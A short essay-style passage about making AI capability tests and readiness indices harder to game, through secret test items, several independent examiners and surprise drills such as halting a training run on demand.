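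Examiners have long made cheating harder by publishing the standard and keeping the questions secret. A learner driver, for example, knows that she must stop at red lights but doesn't know the route. OpenAI did something similar when it replaced a public test with a set of twenty new flaws, and the American government's test of cyber capability is classified. But the public can't check a secret test, and an official could quietly make it easier for a favoured company. Using several examiners with different tests would help. If a cheat had an even chance of getting past each of five independent examiners, it would get past all five only about 3 per cent of the time. In practice the chance would be higher, because a trick that fools one examiner will often fool another.

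Readiness tests are easiest to cheat when they check only whether something exists. A government can quickly set up an ethics committee and score points for it in next year's index. Drills, which firefighters use to help judge a building's readiness, are much harder to fake. Inspectors could ask a company, without warning, to stop a large training run within a day and prove that it had stopped. They could also ask two governments to agree within a week on whether a suspicious data centre was breaking the rules.
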